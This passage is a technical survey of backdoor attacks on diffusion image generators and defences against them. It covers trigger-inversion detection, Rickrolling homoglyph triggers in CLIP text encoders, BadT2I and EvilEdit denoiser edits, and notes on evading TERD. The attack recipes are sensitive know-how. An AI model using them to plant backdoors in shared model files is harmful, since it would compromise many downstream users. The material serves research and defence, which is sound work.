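Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, got rid of the unknown factor by comparing two noise samples, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, that carry the same candidate trigger:

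$$L(r) = \left\|\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{(1)},t)-\epsilon_1\big)-\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{(2)},t)-\epsilon_2\big)\right\| - \lambda\|r\|$$

If $r$ is the real trigger, both brackets contain the same multiple of $r$, and these cancel whatever the multiple is. The last term rewards large patterns because the search could otherwise return $r = 0$.

To build the inputs $x_t$, the defender needs the target image, which they don't know. Mo and colleagues therefore start with the noisiest 1% of steps, where the target hardly matters, and replace it with random noise. After 3,000 iterations they have a rough trigger. They run a ten-step DDIM sampler on it to estimate the target, then use this estimate to refine the trigger for another 1,000 iterations. On CIFAR-10 the whole search took 11 to 24 minutes on one A100 GPU, compared with 30 to 54 hours for training a model from scratch.

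Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, went back to the explicit factor but worked it out for many steps. Their method, PureDiffusion, minimises

$$L(r) = \mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\lambda_t r\|^2$$

For BadDiffusion, Truong and Le's $\lambda_t$ is exactly $c_t$. Their search covers the first 50 sampling steps, and a second stage then refines the trigger with a two-noise comparison much like TERD's. The formula for $\lambda_t$ depends on the attack, so a defender must either guess which attack was used or plant their own backdoor in a copy of the model and measure $\lambda_t$ there. Truong and Le found that the measured values hardly varied with the choice of trigger and target.

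### Searching through the finished images

An effective trigger also makes the generated images much more alike. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-Cleanse*, search for this effect directly. They run the sampler on a batch of noise samples with a candidate trigger, convert the resulting images into CLIP vectors $z_i$, and adjust the trigger to minimise

$$L(r) = 1-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(z_i,z_j)+\lambda\,\ell_e$$

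The term $\ell_e$ penalises images whose entropy, a measure of how varied their pixel values are, is very low or very high. It is included because even clean models have triggers that nobody planted, which make them produce only a solid colour or noise. When Jiang and colleagues left the entropy term out, detection accuracy fell from at least 97% to between 51% and 75%, depending on the attack.

This search doesn't need the attack's correction factor, but every iteration has to run the sampler and calculate gradients through it. The sampler must also be one that activates the backdoor. Jiang and colleagues used the ancestral sampler for BadDiffusion and DDIM for the other two attacks. A defender facing an unknown attack would have to find a suitable sampler by trial and error.

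### Deciding whether a model has a backdoor

The search returns some pattern for every model, including clean ones, so the defender still has to decide whether the model has a backdoor. An and colleagues generate 16 images with the recovered trigger and measure the average distance between pairs of images, which is small if they all show the same target. They also measure how noisy the images are, because a false trigger usually makes a clean model produce poor pictures. A classifier trained on clean models and on models with a different kind of backdoor then decides. If the defender has only clean models, a threshold on either measure works nearly as well.

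Mo and colleagues detect backdoored models by examining the trigger itself. For each value in the image, they calculate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the triggered noise distribution is from the clean one. With unit variance, this equals $r_i^2/2$, where $r_i$ is the trigger's shift in the mean at that value. A trigger that covers the whole image raises the average of these divergences, and a small patch raises their variance. They classify a model as backdoored if either the average or the variance is more than three standard deviations above its mean for clean models.

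The defender can also use the recovered trigger to screen individual inputs, rejecting any noise sample that is more probable under the triggered distribution than the clean one. In tests on 50,000 noise samples, this method made no errors and took under 0.003 seconds per sample. A hosted service that accepts starting noise from its callers could use it as a filter.

PureDiffusion combines both approaches. It uses the KL divergence and also flags a model if images made without the trigger differ from one another at least five times as much as images made with it.

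| Method | Models tested | Detection, as its developers report it | Effect on FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah (An and colleagues) | 151 clean, 296 backdoored | 98% to 100% | Average rise of 3% after removal |
| TERD (Mo and colleagues) | 100 clean, 120 backdoored on CIFAR-10, plus models of faces | 100% | None, as it only detects |
| Diff-Cleanse (Jiang and colleagues) | 177 clean, 196 backdoored | 97% to 100% | Rise of 2.8 to 4.1 after removal, apparently in points |
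| PureDiffusion (Truong and Le) | DDPM and score-based models with three kinds of backdoor | "Near-perfect" | None, as it only detects |

Other researchers have got worse results when rerunning Elijah. For VillanDiffusion with deterministic samplers on CIFAR-10, An and colleagues report that Elijah classified every model correctly. Jiang and colleagues got 62% accuracy, and the triggers it recovered activated the backdoor only 9% of the time. When Mo and colleagues ran Elijah on VillanDiffusion, it correctly identified 62% of the backdoored models but only 3% of the clean ones.

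The results for TrojDiff are harder to reconcile. An and colleagues report 98% accuracy for Elijah and Jiang and colleagues report 100%, but when Mo and colleagues reran it, it labelled every model as backdoored, including the clean ones. The choice of targets may explain part of the difference, because Jiang and colleagues tested only backdoors with a single target image, while Mo and colleagues included whole classes as targets.

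Results for TERD also conflict. Mo and colleagues report perfect detection even at a poison rate of 2%, but Truong and Le found that both TERD and Elijah often failed at low poison rates and on complex triggers. A method's near-100% detection rate seems to depend on the models and settings its developers chose, so a defender can't count on it with an unfamiliar model.

### Removing the backdoor

A defender who finds a backdoor can simply discard the model. To save it instead, An and colleagues retrain it to treat triggered noise like clean noise. They keep a frozen copy of the model, $\epsilon_f$, and train the original on the sum of three losses. Two of them are

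$$\mathbb E_\epsilon\|\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau)-\epsilon_f(\epsilon)\| \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb E_\epsilon\|\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon)-\epsilon_f(\epsilon)\|$$

The left-hand loss trains the model to respond to triggered noise as the frozen copy responds to clean noise, while the right-hand loss keeps its response to clean noise unchanged. Together they disabled the attacker's trigger within 20 updates, but a new search then found another pattern that still produced the target. So An and colleagues added the ordinary training loss, using either 10% of the real training data or the same number of images generated by the backdoored model, and the two worked equally well. The backdoored model can supply clean training data because the attacker preserved its ability to generate normal images from clean noise.

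In the example that An and colleagues plot, using all three losses reduced the attack success rate to zero within five epochs. Fine-tuning on the clean data alone left it close to 100%, so adapting a downloaded model to new images may not remove a backdoor. The method also worked on a BadDiffusion model used for inpainting, where an attacker could realistically deliver the trigger, and the model still repaired images almost as well as before.

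Jiang and colleagues remove parts of the network instead. They estimate how much each channel, one of the parallel feature maps inside a layer, contributes to the loss on clean and on triggered inputs. They then delete the 1% to 2% of channels that matter most to the backdoor relative to normal use, and fine-tune the rest on generated images. A pruning method that doesn't use the trigger had to delete 5% to 13% of the channels to remove the backdoor, and it increased the FID by 4.4 to 8.5, compared with 2.8 to 4.1 for their method. Even recovered triggers that rarely activated the backdoor were enough to identify the right channels.

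The attack success rate fell by between 0.78 and 1. The smallest reductions were for TrojDiff models of celebrity faces. Some of these models target a class of faces that they also generate without a trigger, so their rate can't be expected to reach zero.

The two removal methods are hard to compare on image quality. The 3% average for Elijah is a relative change, and results for individual groups of models ranged from 31% better to 17% worse. If the FID increases for Diff-Cleanse are in points, they are considerably larger. A rise of 3.5 points would be an increase of about a third for a model like Chou and colleagues' backdoored CIFAR-10 models, which had an FID of around 10.

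### Where trigger inversion can fail

All four methods assume that the trigger is a fixed pattern added to the noise. An attacker who marked the noise differently, for example by correlating neighbouring values, could keep the mean at zero, leaving no shift to recover. BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion all add a pattern, so tests on them don't show whether the methods would find other kinds of noise trigger. The methods can't be expected to find text triggers either, because those attacks use clean starting noise.

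A very faint pattern may also escape detection. When Mo and colleagues scaled triggers down to a tenth of their normal strength, TERD began to miss TrojDiff models. They consider this a minor problem because such weak triggers also badly damaged the model's clean images, which they attribute to the overlap between clean and triggered noise. But a faint trigger spread over the whole image overlaps little with clean noise, and it would still score low on TERD's measure. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations in every value has an average divergence of only 0.005 and no variance. Truong and Le also warn that a trigger made to resemble ordinary noise could get past TERD. An obvious test would be to run TERD on the optimised faint triggers of Li and colleagues.

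The assumption that a backdoor has a single target image is less of a problem than it used to be. Elijah relies on it because it looks for outputs that closely resemble each other, and pictures of a class such as horses vary too much. TERD uses only the trigger to decide whether a model is backdoored, and it detected every TrojDiff model, including those that target a class. Jiang and colleagues also report perfect detection for class targets, and their recovered triggers produced the right class about 70% of the time. However, they lowered the similarity at which two images count as alike from 0.9 to 0.75 for these models, and a defender wouldn't know in advance to do this.

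The search also needs gradients, which require access to the model's weights. Truong and Le describe a setting in which the defender sees only the noise, the intermediate results and the final image, but their procedure for it still plants a backdoor in a copy of the model and calculates gradients through the denoiser, which a customer of a hosted service couldn't do.

An and colleagues tested two ways an attacker who knows about Elijah might try to evade it. In one, the attacker added Elijah's removal loss to the backdoor training. In the other, the attacker trained step $T$ only on clean data, because Elijah checks only that step. The backdoor stopped working in both cases. This supports the idea that the shift has to persist from the first step, though an attacker might find a less direct way to evade the search.

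The same search can help an attacker. An and colleagues noticed that recovered triggers usually differ from the planted ones but still activate the backdoor, and Truong and Le found that some work better than the originals. An attacker can therefore train a backdoor briefly and replace its trigger with a recovered one. Truong and Le report that this raised the attack success rate to nearly 100% and cut training time by a factor of up to 20.

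## Text triggers planted in the text encoder

An attacker who uses text triggers doesn't need to control the starting noise. Struppek and colleagues planted their triggers in the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and left the rest of the generator unchanged. Their attack, known as Rickrolling after the internet prank, requires no images. The attacker starts with a copy of the clean encoder and any collection of English sentences. Struppek and colleagues used captions from the public dataset LAION-Aesthetics.

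### Training against a frozen copy

The attacker loads the clean encoder twice. One copy, the teacher $E$, stays frozen, and the other, the student $\tilde E$, becomes the backdoored encoder. Let $v$ be an ordinary caption, $v\oplus t$ the same caption with the trigger in it, and $y_t$ the text that the attacker wants the generator to follow instead. The backdoor loss averages over a batch $X$ of captions:

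$$L_{\text{backdoor}} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{v\in X} d\big(E(y_t),\,\tilde E(v\oplus t)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the negative cosine similarity, which is lowest when the two outputs point in the same direction. Minimising this loss pulls the student's encoding of the triggered caption towards the teacher's encoding of the target text. With no other loss, the student would drift towards the target on ordinary captions too, so a utility loss holds a separate batch $X'$ of clean captions in place:

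$$L_{\text{utility}} = \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w\in X'} d\big(E(w),\,\tilde E(w)\big)$$

The student trains on the weighted sum

$$L = L_{\text{utility}} + \beta\,L_{\text{backdoor}}$$

with $\beta = 0.1$. Each step uses 128 clean captions and usually 32 triggered ones.

The target text $y_t$ determines what the backdoor does. To replace the whole prompt, the attacker uses one fixed sentence as $y_t$ for every caption and swaps every Latin "o" in the caption for the trigger character. To change a single attribute, the attacker swaps only one letter and forms $y_t$ by replacing the word that contains the trigger with a phrase such as "black and white photo". The student then learns to add the attribute while keeping the rest of the scene.

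### From keystroke to image

In most of their experiments, Struppek and colleagues used homoglyphs as triggers. These are characters that look alike but have different codes, such as the Latin "o" (U+006F) and the Cyrillic "о" (U+043E). They had noticed in earlier work that a single non-Latin character can bias the output of even an untampered model.

Suppose a user copies the prompt "a boat on a lake" from a website where someone has replaced an "o" with the Cyrillic one. The prompt looks normal, but the altered word no longer matches its usual token, so the tokenizer splits it into pieces, including one that almost never occurs in English text. The backdoored text encoder has been trained to output vectors close to those for a photo of Rick Astley when it receives that piece. The denoiser then uses these vectors to generate an image of him.

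Greek, Korean and Armenian lookalikes worked about as well as the Cyrillic letter, and so did emojis at the end of the prompt. Ordinary words can also serve as triggers. The attack sometimes leaves traces of the original prompt in the picture, especially when the trigger is in a keyword after the main description. This is probably because each token's vector in CLIP's text encoder depends only on that token and the ones before it. A trigger placed after "a man sitting at a table" can't change the vectors for those words, though it can still change the vectors for the padding that follows.

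### How well the attack works

Struppek and colleagues don't report an attack success rate because they consider the outcome too qualitative for one. Instead, they use a z-score to measure whether the trigger makes different prompts look alike to the encoder. They take the average cosine similarity between pairs of triggered prompts, subtract the average for the same pairs without the trigger, and divide by the variance of the similarities without the trigger. A true z-score would divide by the standard deviation, so their values exaggerate the effect. The difference between the two averages can hardly exceed 1, so a score of 102 corresponds to at most about ten standard deviations.

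The table gives averages over five encoders, each with a different target prompt.

| Training | z-score | Similarity to target text | Similarity to clean encoder, no trigger | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean encoder) | 0.39 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 17.05 |
| Utility loss only | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 17.68 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | 81.07 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 17.55 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 101.94 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 17.54 |
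| $\beta = 1$ | 99.85 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 16.85 |
| $\beta = 10$ | −118.71 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 140.91 |
| Backdoor loss only | 524.93 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 155.49 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the FID is half a point worse than the clean encoder's, but training on the utility loss alone raises it just as much. The fine-tuning seems to cause the small loss of quality, and the backdoor adds nothing measurable. The last row has the best z-score, but that encoder is useless on normal prompts, so the z-score means little unless the utility figures are also good.

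The generated pictures show that the backdoor works. With the trigger present, their average CLIP similarity to the target prompt was 30.8 (100 is a perfect match). Pictures that the clean generator made directly from target prompts scored 30.3, but on a larger set of prompts, so the small difference is not meaningful. After training on the utility loss alone, the score was 15.7, because the pictures still showed what the caption described.

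Planting a single backdoor took 100 training steps, or about 100 seconds on one V100 graphics card, with 64 triggered captions per step. Using more than 3,200 triggered captions in total brought no further improvement.

Struppek and colleagues planted up to 32 backdoors in one encoder, each with its own trigger character. With whole-prompt targets, the z-score and a similarity measure fell as the number of backdoors grew, while the FID unexpectedly improved. Struppek and colleagues describe the similarity measure as similarity to the clean encoder in the paper's text, but as similarity to the target in a figure caption. Even with 32 backdoors, the triggers reliably produced their targets, and the encoder's accuracy at matching ImageNet photos with their class names declined only slightly. With attribute targets, none of the measures changed much, presumably because adding a phrase to a caption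 disturbs the encoder less than discarding the caption.

### Why the denoiser can stay as it is

If $\tilde E(v\oplus t)$ equalled $E(y_t)$, the denoiser's cross-attention would compute the same keys and values as for the target text, and the same starting noise would produce the same image as prompting with that text directly. In practice the match is only approximate. Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, but this makes little difference, since training with mean squared error, which does compare lengths, gave nearly the same results.

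An attacker who alters only the text encoder is limited to what the image generator can already produce. Struppek and colleagues point out that if the generator's developers had removed a concept from the training data, a backdoor aimed at that concept would fail.

The argument applies to any system that uses the same encoder. Struppek and colleagues put their encoder with 32 backdoors, unadapted, into CLIP Retrieval, a search engine for the images in the LAION-5B dataset that contains no diffusion model. They searched 32 times for an oil painting of a boat on a lake, changing only the trigger character, and each time the top results were close to that trigger's target. A single tampered file can thus compromise many products whose developers never had contact with the attacker, and encoder files do circulate. *TWIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted 114,700 downloads for the most popular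 text encoder on Civitai, a site for sharing generative models.

### Removing concepts from an encoder

The same training can make a generator safer. The developer uses an unwanted word as the trigger and an empty string as the target attribute, so that the encoder treats the prompt as if the word weren't there. Struppek and colleagues did this with words for nudity, and prompts containing those words no longer produced explicit images. A prompt about taking a shower could still produce them, because it implies nudity without using any of the words.

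Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors*, applied the method to people's names. They trained CLIP text encoders to treat a celebrity's name as the word "human", and added a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values. To test the result, they gave CLIP photos of a person and a list of names and checked whether it picked the right one. They had chosen only people whom the original model recognised. After the training it recognised none of them, even with 64 names removed at once, and the encodings of other captions kept a similarity above 0.99. The ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.68 percentage points without the penalty and apparently by only 0.05 with it. (The text labels both figures "without", which must be a slip.)

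In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a prompt with Adam Sandler's name then gave a picture of some other person, much like the original model's picture for "person". Hintersdorf and colleagues show this only with a few example pictures. They suspect that other ways of referring to someone, such as "Terminator" for Arnold Schwarzenegger, get around the removal, since the encoder has learned to replace one specific name. The original encoder is still freely available, so anyone who runs the generator on their own computer can put it back. The method offers more protection in a hosted service, where users can't change the encoder.

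### Distortion in prompts without a trigger

In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) argue that these backdoors affect normal prompts more than earlier results suggest. They planted a Rickrolling backdoor with the target attribute "black and white photo" and then requested black-and-white photos without the trigger. The backdoored model often failed to produce them. For example, it drew a cat in colour when asked for a black-and-white photo of one.

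Their explanation starts from the drift vector, the difference between the two encoders' outputs for the same prompt: $\Delta f(x) = f_{\text{bd}}(x) - f_{\text{clean}}(x)$. Between a prompt $x_0$ at the target and a prompt that differs from it by a small amount $\delta$, the drift changes by roughly

$$\Delta f(x_0+\delta) - \Delta f(x_0) \approx J_\Delta\,\delta$$

The Jacobian $J_\Delta$ is a matrix that describes how quickly the drift changes with distance from $x_0$. According to Chen and Zhu, the utility loss keeps the target nearly fixed, so $\Delta f(x_0)$ is small. But the backdoor loss draws many triggered prompts to the target, so the space around it has to warp, which makes $J_\Delta$ large.

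They also argue that $J_\Delta$ has low rank, so it acts in only a few directions. In the simplest case it has the form $\sigma ab^\top$, and the extra drift is $\sigma(b\cdot\delta)\,a$. Only the component of a prompt change along $b$ then has an effect, and it always pushes the output along $a$. If "black and white" corresponds to roughly the same direction whatever the subject, this would explain why photos of cats, bridges and cakes all go wrong together.

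Chen and Zhu tested this account on pairs of similar prompts, such as "grayscale photo" and "monochrome photo" of the same subject. They divided the difference in drift by the distance between the prompts in the clean encoder, and calculated how much of the variation lay along its two main directions. Both values were higher around the target style than around neutral prompts. This fits the geometric account but doesn't establish that the competition between the two losses causes the warping.

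For the size of the effect they use the semantic drift score, part of a set of measures called SEMAD:

$$\text{SDS}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\,f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big)$$

In a comparison of 120 prompts related to the target with 120 neutral ones, the related prompts drifted on average 9.43 times as much for the black-and-white target, 3.17 times for a "blurry" target, and 1.50 times for a dog target. These ratios don't show the absolute size of the drift. If the neutral prompts drifted by about 0.02, as the 0.98 similarity measured by Struppek and colleagues would suggest, the black-and-white prompts would drift by about 0.19.

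Chen and Zhu also generated images with both models from the same starting noise and compared how well the images matched the prompt. In the worst cases, CLIP similarity for the black-and-white prompts fell by up to 0.10, about a third of its usual value. The difference from the neutral prompts was statistically significant (t = −3.61, p < 0.001). With the dog as target, there was no significant difference (t = 0.21, p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu report severe failures among the worst-affected dog prompts, but their data hardly support this. At the worst 5%, the loss was 0.026 for related prompts and 0.023 for unrelated ones, and at the worst 1%, the unrelated prompts did marginally worse.

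The two sets of results are compatible, because Struppek and colleagues averaged over thousands of general captions. If one caption in a hundred is for a black-and-white photo and each of these loses 0.10, the average falls by only 0.001. So clean behaviour is preserved on average but not near the target, at least for styles.

It is less certain that the backdoor itself causes the damage. Chen and Zhu fine-tuned a clean encoder for comparison, but they tested it on general prompts, not black-and-white ones. A better control would be an encoder trained on the utility loss alone and tested on the black-and-white prompts. The utility loss also protects only prompts like those in its batches. If few of the captions mention black-and-white photos, the drift may come from this gap in the training data, which would make it avoidable rather than inherent in encoder backdoors. Changing the encoder's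 weights does seem to matter, since black-and-white prompts were hardly affected when Chen and Zhu created the backdoor by adding a new word vector and left the weights alone.

If Chen and Zhu are right, removing names could have a similar side effect on words close in meaning to "human". Hintersdorf and colleagues checked that prompts with the neutral word "human" kept their encoding, but Chen and Zhu's theory predicts that the encoding of the target word changes little while the encodings of words close to it change more.

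### Other encoders, and several at once

Li and colleagues reran the Rickrolling attack on three generators. Its attack success rate was 91% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0% on version 2.1 and 79% on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which has two text encoders. Unsuitable training settings probably caused the 0% result, because their own attack, TWIST, reached 98% on version 2.1.

TWIST changes a single layer of the encoder by direct calculation, which takes 25 seconds and needs no training data. If $k$ is the direction of the layer's usual input when the trigger is present, and $a$ is the change the attacker wants in the layer's output, the edit amounts to replacing the weight matrix $W$ with $W + ak^\top$. An input $x$ then gives $Wx + (k\cdot x)\,a$, which is close to the original output unless $x$ resembles $k$. Li and colleagues report an average success rate of 91%. They advertise a 78% improvement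 over the best earlier method, but that method attacks the denoiser, and Rickrolling reached 90% in the same test.

Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders: CLIP-L, the larger CLIP-G, and T5-XXL, a language model that accounts for most of the encoders' combined 5.6 billion parameters. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained each encoder separately with the Rickrolling losses, then tried every combination of altered and clean encoders. They also repeated the attacks with low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to the frozen weights.

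| Target | Encoders that have to be altered | ASR, all their weights trained | ASR, adapters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | All three | 97.8% | 99% |
| Style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 99.6% | 100% |
| Object (a dog becomes a cat, a cup or something else) | CLIP-G | 100% | 99% |
| Action ("pointing" becomes "touching", for example) | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 77% |

Clean encoders therefore offer some protection against replacing the whole prompt. That attack worked 70% of the time when only the two CLIP encoders were altered. Clean encoders offer no protection against the object swap, which works if the victim loads just one bad file. Altering all three encoders didn't raise the success rate for actions above 76%, perhaps because the denoiser also strongly affects how figures interact. The adapters contain at most 0.2% as many parameters as the three encoders together, so attacking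 a larger encoder takes few extra resources. The tests were small, with 50 captions for the whole-prompt and style targets, so differences of a point or two don't matter.

The evidence that these backdoors don't affect images from normal prompts is weaker. Chen and colleagues report CLIP scores of around 15 between captions and the images generated from them, for both the clean and backdoored models. Struppek and colleagues got about the same score for images and unrelated text, so the measurement seems to be wrong. The FID, which is more informative, was 24.5 for the clean model and between 24.3 and 25.0 with the adapters. But it too is an average over 10,000 general captions, so it would barely change with the kind of drift around the target that Chen and Zhu found.

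## Text triggers planted in the denoiser and its cross-attention

The main limit of text-encoder attacks is that they can only produce images the generator can already generate. An attacker who changes the denoiser can avoid this limit by training it to produce a new image, such as a particular logo, when the prompt contains a trigger. The text encoder doesn't need to be changed.

In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in this way. The trigger in their attack, BadT2I, is a zero-width space, a Unicode character that is invisible on screen but still reaches the text encoder. They put it at the start of the prompt, where it can change the vectors of all words that follow.

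### Fine-tuning against a frozen copy

BadT2I has three versions, for three kinds of target. The pixel version puts a fixed picture, 128 by 128 pixels, in the upper left corner of the image. Let $c$ be the vectors of an ordinary caption, $c_{tr}$ the vectors of the same caption with the trigger, and $\epsilon_f$ a frozen copy of the clean denoiser. The attacker pastes the patch onto training images and minimises the sum of two losses:

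$$\mathbb E\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t^{\text{patch}},t,c_{tr})-\epsilon\|^2 \;+\; \mathbb E\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_f(z_t,t,c)\|^2$$

The left-hand loss is the ordinary diffusion loss on patched images with triggered captions. The right-hand loss keeps the denoiser's output on clean captions close to the frozen copy's.

The style version needs no altered images. It replaces the left-hand loss with

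$$\mathbb E\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{tr})-\epsilon_f(z_t,t,c_{\text{style}})\|^2$$

where $c_{\text{style}}$ encodes the caption with a phrase such as "black and white photo" added. The denoiser learns to react to the invisible character as the clean model reacts to the phrase. Rickrolling trains the text encoder on the same principle, but it matches text vectors where BadT2I matches noise predictions.

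For the object version, which turns a dog into a cat, Zhai and colleagues used 250 captioned pictures of each animal. The frozen copy receives a noisy cat picture with its true caption. The model in training receives the same noisy picture, but its caption includes the trigger and says "dog" instead of "cat", and it must match the frozen copy's prediction. The utility loss uses the dog pictures with their normal captions. In both of these versions the frozen copy supplies the training targets, so the attacker is again limited to what the clean model can draw, and only the pixel version teaches the model something new.

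| Version | Target | Training steps | ASR | FID without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | – | – | – | 12.97 |
| Pixel | Landscape photo | 2,000 | 97.8% | 13.00 |
| Pixel | Letter M | 2,000 | 98.8% | 13.44 |
| Pixel | Line drawing of a face | 2,000 | 88.5% | 13.30 |
| Object | Dog becomes cat | 8,000 | 65.8% | 12.75 |
| Object | Motorbike becomes bicycle | 8,000 | 73.0% | 12.95 |
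| Style | Black and white photo | 8,000 | 75.7% | 13.16 |
| Style | Watercolour | 8,000 | 60.1% | 13.25 |
| Style | Oil painting | 8,000 | 64.9% | 13.16 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that diffusion models learn pixels faster than meanings. The table fits this, but part of the gap may come from how they measured it. They trained a separate classifier to judge each kind of backdoor, and a fixed patch in a fixed corner is much easier to recognise than a watercolour style.

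The object backdoor generalizes beyond the words in its training captions. When the prompt contained the trigger and "puppy", which never appeared in the fine-tuning data, the model drew a kitten. Attention maps also show the trigger acting on the parts of the image that each backdoor is meant to change. With the pixel backdoor, attention to the trigger concentrates on the patch. With the object backdoor, it falls on the nose, whiskers and ears, which distinguish a cat from a dog, and with the style backdoor it spreads over the whole image.

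The frozen copy helps preserve image quality. Zhai and colleagues compared their pixel attack with plain poisoning, which mixes patched images into normal training without a utility loss term. After 4,000 steps, plain poisoning gave a worse FID at every setting and reproduced the patch less accurately.

They then replaced the invisible character with a phrase made of common words, "I love diffusion". After plain poisoning, prompts that contained only some of these words also produced the patch. To prevent this, they added parts of the phrase to half of the clean captions in the utility loss, and in half of the cases put the whole phrase somewhere other than the start. The backdoor then responded only to the complete phrase at the start of the prompt.

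Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove the backdoor. After 10,000 further steps on clean data, the average squared error between the generated and intended patch was still only 0.068. Inserting the trigger at the start of some clean captions during fine-tuning removed the backdoor quickly, while inserting it at random positions worked more slowly. Both methods require the defender to know the trigger already.

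### Triggers that barely change the prompt

A frozen text encoder limits the choice of trigger. In the text-to-image part of VillanDiffusion, Chou and colleagues tested ten caption triggers on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained a small LoRA correction to the denoiser for 50,000 steps and left the text encoder alone. Each caption served twice, once with its own image $x$ and once with the trigger appended and a fixed target picture $y$:

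$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2+\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(y_t,t,c')\|^2$$

Here $c'$ stands for the caption's vectors with the trigger. Chou and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between $c$ and $c'$, which they call caption similarity, and found that the backdoor works when it is low. They tested triggers on two datasets, one of celebrity faces and one of 833 Pokémon pictures. The invented word "mignneko" had low caption similarity and worked in both. The word "anonymous" had low similarity with the face captions but high similarity with the Pokémon captions, and it worked only for the faces. Whether a trigger works therefore depends on the captions it is added to.

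A high similarity ruins the attack because, when $c$ and $c'$ are almost equal, the text gives the denoiser almost no information about whether to produce $x$ or $y$. The squared error is then lowest for a denoiser that treats the two as equally likely, and sampling with it should produce the target about half of the time, with or without the trigger. Chou and colleagues observed that the target became equally likely for clean and triggered captions as the similarity rose. This failure is worse for the attacker than a trigger that does nothing, because ordinary users will see the target and notice that something is wrong.

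Rickrolling avoids the problem by retraining the encoder to move triggered prompts away from clean ones. An attacker who changes only the denoiser can't change how far apart the encoder places them. This may be one reason so many of these attacks use odd characters and invented words.

### Calculating the backdoor instead of training it

An attacker can also change the denoiser's key and value matrices directly. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, do this without any training data. Let $W$ be one of the clean matrices, $c_{tr}$ the vector of the trigger and $c_{tar}$ the vector of the target. They look for a new matrix $W^*$ that gives the trigger the key or value that belongs to the target, and that otherwise stays close to $W$:

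$$W^*=\arg\min_{W'}\;\|W'c_{tr}-Wc_{tar}\|^2+\lambda\|W'-W\|_F^2$$

The last term is the sum of the squared changes in all the matrix's entries, and $\lambda$ sets how much they count. The whole expression is quadratic in $W'$, so it has a single minimum, where the derivative is zero:

$$(W^*c_{tr}-Wc_{tar})\,c_{tr}^\top+\lambda(W^*-W)=0$$

Collecting the terms in $W^*$ on one side gives

$$W^*=(W c_{tar}c_{tr}^\top+\lambda W)\,(c_{tr}c_{tr}^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

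The inverse exists for every positive $\lambda$. *REDEditing* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same solution for EvilEdit, with $W$ factored out of the bracket.

A simpler form shows what the edit does. Subtracting $W$ from both sides and multiplying out leaves

$$W^*=W+\frac{W(c_{tar}-c_{tr})\,c_{tr}^\top}{\|c_{tr}\|^2+\lambda}$$

As with TWIST's edit of the text encoder, the more an input overlaps with the trigger, the more its output changes, here in the direction $W(c_{tar}-c_{tr})$. Take two dimensions, with $W=I$, $c_{tr}=(1,0)$, $c_{tar}=(0,1)$ and $\lambda=0.1$. The new matrix is

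$$W^*=\begin{pmatrix}0.09&0\\0.91&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Input | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0.91) |
| Vector at right angles to it (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Vector that overlaps with it (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.05, 1.35) |

The trigger now produces almost the same output as the target, and a smaller $\lambda$ would bring it closer. The output for the vector at right angles to the trigger doesn't change. The output for the overlapping vector moves 0.6 times as far as the trigger's, which is a problem if that vector belongs to a word people use.

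Wang and colleagues' triggers are often phrases, so they have to deal with this overlap. In one example, the trigger is "beautiful cat" and the target is a gun, but "beautiful" and "cat" should keep their normal meanings when they appear separately. Wang and colleagues therefore whitelist the individual words and require the keys and values for those words to stay the same.

Whitelisting a word can disturb vectors that resemble it but have nothing in common with the trigger. Suppose, in the same example, that (0.6, 0.8) is on the whitelist and its squared error counts as much as the trigger's. The edit then moves it by only 0.10, compared with 0.77 without the whitelist, and still sends the trigger to (0.13, 0.87). But it also moves (0, 1), which the plain edit left alone, to (0.56, 0.44). Few real words may have such vectors, since whatever resembles "cat" usually resembles "beautiful cat"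 too, but any that do are unprotected unless they are also on the whitelist.

When the target is a specific image, Wang and colleagues use textual inversion to find a word vector that reproduces the image, then use that vector as $c_{tar}$. An edit takes less than a second on a consumer graphics card and changes 2.2% of the parameters. They report attack success rates of up to 100%, and up to 90% after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning all the weights.

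In an independent test, *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also measured a 100% success rate for EvilEdit, compared with 91% for VillanDiffusion and 54% for BadT2I. EvilEdit's FID on ordinary prompts was 24.21, against 24.49 for the clean model. Success rates depend heavily on the choice of target and judge, so common benchmarks such as *BackdoorDM* (2025) are useful, but EvilEdit is clearly effective and has very little effect on ordinary image quality.

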